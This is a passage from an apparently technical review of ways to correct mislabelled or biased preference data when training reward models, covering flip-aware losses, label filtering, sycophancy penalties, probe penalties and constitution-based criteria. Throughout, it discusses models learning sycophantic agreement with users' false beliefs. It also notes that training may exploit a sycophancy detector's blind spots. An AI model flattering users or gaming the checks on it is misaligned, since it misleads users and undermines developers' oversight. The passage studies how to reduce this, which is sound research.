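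Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to know ε by using a symmetric loss, which means that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for any score gap z. If a share ε of labels is flipped, the expected loss on a pair becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

If the error rate ε is the same for every pair and below one half, the reward model that minimises this loss also minimises the loss on clean labels. If ε varies between pairs, the factor 1 − 2ε is negative for any pair whose labels are mostly wrong, and the loss is then lower when the model ranks that pair in the wrong order.

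To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues generated a random rule that assigned each pair a flip probability based on its features. They flipped the label whenever this probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the rule to control how many labels they flipped. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test labels for Pythia-1B, a small language model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary method | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
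|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% of labels reversed, FA-DPO reached 78.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best alternative.

FA-DPO did about as well with 40% of labels reversed as with 20%. The simulated flips follow a fixed rule, and once the flip model has learned it, a reversed label is as informative as a correct one. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by letting the flip model use only the length features. People's errors are unlikely to be as regular as the simulated flips, so the same result would be surprising with real mistakes.

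The row with no added flips is more informative about real errors. FA-DPO was 4.8 points more accurate than the ordinary method there, but its answers were no better. They beat the starting model's answers in 66.9% of comparisons, compared with 67.0% for the ordinary method. An AI judge labelled UltraFeedback, including the test pairs, so matching that judge's biases would count as correct in the accuracy score.

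Different values of p and ε can also produce the same loss. The predicted probability of the recorded label is 0.32 both when p = 0.8 and ε = 0.8 and when p = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. In the first case, the label contradicts a sound preference and is probably reversed. In the second, the label is accurate, but the language model wrongly gives it a low probability.

The paper's proofs don't determine which case applies. One shows that the language model learns the clean preferences if the flip estimates are accurate, and another shows that the flip estimates converge if the language model already predicts the clean preferences. In practice, the outcome depends on the early predictions and the choice of features. If most raters agree with users' misconceptions, the language model is likely to learn to agree with them early, and the flip model may then treat the few correct labels as mistakes.

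Pan and colleagues drop suspicious labels instead of reversing them. Their method, SelectiveRM, scores single answers and uses optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets of items so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. It pairs labelled answers with the reward model's predictions, and the difference grows when the texts differ in meaning or when the label differs from the prediction. The method leaves the items with the largest differences unpaired, and training ignores them. Developers choose what share of the data to keep, ideally the share with correct labels. On safety data with simulated label flips, the predictions explained 77% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 64% for ordinary training.

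Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble the systematic patterns of clean data. A shared misconception produces such errors. If 70% of the labels on similar answers about the medicines are mistaken approvals, dropping the 30% that don't fit removes every correct label.

### Penalising agreement

A developer can also leave the labels alone and subtract something from the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They require that the trained model agree with a false stance no more often than the starting model did. Of all the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training finds it if the reward on prompts with a false stance becomes

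r(x, y) − λ(x)A(x, y), where λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}.

As before, A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for the two groups.

If the reward for every agreeing answer about the medicines is 1 higher than for every correction, the penalty is 1 at every β. Agreement then stays at its starting rate of 30% instead of rising to 76% at β = 2. In the earlier case, where a few outstanding answers made agreement fall under light training and rise under strong training, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and about 0.53 at β = 2. A penalty based on the average tilt would not have prevented that rise, because the average tilt in that case favours corrections.

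The penalty lowers the scores of all agreeing answers to a prompt equally, so it preserves their order, and training can still favour the clearer or kinder ones. It doesn't reduce the starting model's 30% rate of agreement. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all prompts with a false stance. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

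Developers need to know which users are wrong and which answers agree with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit, for instance when an answer selects only the facts that suit the user, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers about the medicines. With β = 2 and a penalty of 1, agreement rises to 49%, and the detector now misses about two thirds of the agreeing answers. Even an unlimited penalty on the agreeing answers it catches would leave agreement at 39%. With β = 5 and a penalty of 1, agreement reaches 93%.

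Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they point to an earlier experiment in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal state, on examples labelled as sycophantic or not. They used the probe to give each answer a sycophancy score and subtracted λ times that score from the reward. They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across 32 answers to the same prompt.

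The researchers tested this by requesting feedback on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion had made the feedback more positive. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32. As N grew, selecting answers by the original reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while selecting by the penalised reward made it follow less closely.

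This is good evidence that a penalty can counteract a bias that a real reward model already has. It is weaker evidence about factual errors, since liking a poem is not a false belief. Papadatos and Freedman also left for later work the question of whether the penalty makes answers worse in other ways. Best-of-N only selects among answers that an unchanged model writes, but a model trained against the probe might learn to write sycophantic answers that the probe misses.

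### Removing a cue or fixing its sign

Fein and colleagues tried to remove unwanted cues from inside reward models. To find the direction that represents length, they averaged the model's internal states for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short correct ones. If d is this direction, scaled to length one, and h is the internal state for a new answer, the edited state is

h − (d·h)d,

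which no longer varies along d. The reward model then computes its score from the edited state.

The edit worked well for length. In DeBERTa, it reduced the correlation between length and reward on a public benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five reward models each chose among 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Fein and colleagues could not use this method to reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. They suggest that agreement lies along the same direction as useful information in the reward model. A single direction for "matches what the user said" doesn't separate users who are right about the medicines from users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem only if the developer already knows which stances are false.

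In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make the cues visible by building the reward from named criteria. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on these criteria. To set the initial weights, they had three open-weight models rank answers according to the constitution and fitted the weights to each model's rankings.

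For one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. In an ordinary reward model, this bias would have been hidden among the parameters, but here a developer could see it and change the weight. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with increasingly strong penalties, selected the highest-scoring answers, and trained the models to imitate them. The trained models then rated texts on a five-point scale after the user had praised or criticised them. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between ratings given after praise and after criticism in all three models. The effect carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

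They also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which undesirable behaviour can't have a positive weight and desirable behaviour can't have a negative one. When the rankings favour sycophancy, the constraint will usually set sycophancy's weight to zero, which removes the reward for it without adding a penalty. Other criteria, such as avoiding harsh feedback, may still favour answers that agree with the user.

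The sign-constrained version gave similar results overall, so the evidence doesn't show how much the constraints add. In a separate test, Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to labels for job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned much of the bias, while those trained with named criteria changed little, with or without sign constraints. Most of the protection therefore came from the restricted set of criteria, which could record that an answer treated men and women differently but not which gender it favoured.

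### When the detector shares the raters' error

Almost all of these corrections rely on an error detector, which may be an AI judge, a probe or the language model's own predictions. A detector with the same misconception as the raters can make the error worse. In the example with three wrong labels for every correct one and weights of 0.88 and 0.05, the weights swap if the detector mistakes the correct answer for the biased one. The correct labels' share of the total weight then falls to under 2%, compared with 25% without correction.

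Horter and colleagues' 20 checked examples per bias guard against such a reversal, as long as whoever checks them doesn't hold the same misconception. Their robustness test did not cover shared misconceptions, because it added random noise to the judge's scores and a shared misconception is not random. The weights still did more good than harm at 57% accuracy, but the researchers only recalculated the weights and did not train new models.

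Pressure may also bias a detector's assessment of the facts, because the detector needs the user's stance to decide whether an answer agrees with it. A developer can split the work between two judges. One would check the claim about the medicines without being told who believes it, and the other would check only whether the answer endorses the claim.

With Gaebler and colleagues' sycophancy score, a grader can detect pressure from the user's opinion without knowing the facts. The grader gets a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the model's judgment has changed. If a model calls a proof sound only when the user likes it, the grader can detect this even if it can't follow the proof. If the model and the grader both miss a mistake in the proof whatever the user says, the judgment doesn't change and the answer gets no penalty.

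Penalising agreement is best suited to errors caused by social pressure, because agreement is usually easier to recognise than truth. Weighting by difficulty suits errors from a lack of expertise when raters guess, since the developer only needs to know which questions are hard. If raters rely on length or polish instead, removing that cue from the reward model is more promising. Estimating how likely a label is to be flipped suits errors with a visible pattern, such as mistakes on long and tiring answers. None of these methods can correct a misconception that the raters and the detector share, unless the developer adds verified answers from elsewhere.

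The tests on simulated labels probably overstate what developers can expect from real ones. In each case, the researchers chose the error, and the method had information that matched it. Horter and colleagues used named biases, and Xu and colleagues used features of the answers. Pan and colleagues added flips to datasets that already seemed fairly clean. An automatic tool flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in those datasets as suspicious, compared with 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, another collection of human preferences. Some of the flagged labels must be mistakes, but many may come from people who reasonably disagreed about two similar answers, and removing or reversing those labels would discard real preferences.

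The sycophancy experiments are closer to practice in one respect, because the bias was already present in Papadatos and Freedman's reward model and in Gemma's rankings rather than planted. Both experiments measured how far feedback followed the user's opinion, but neither tested whether a penalty makes a model more accurate when a user is wrong about a fact.
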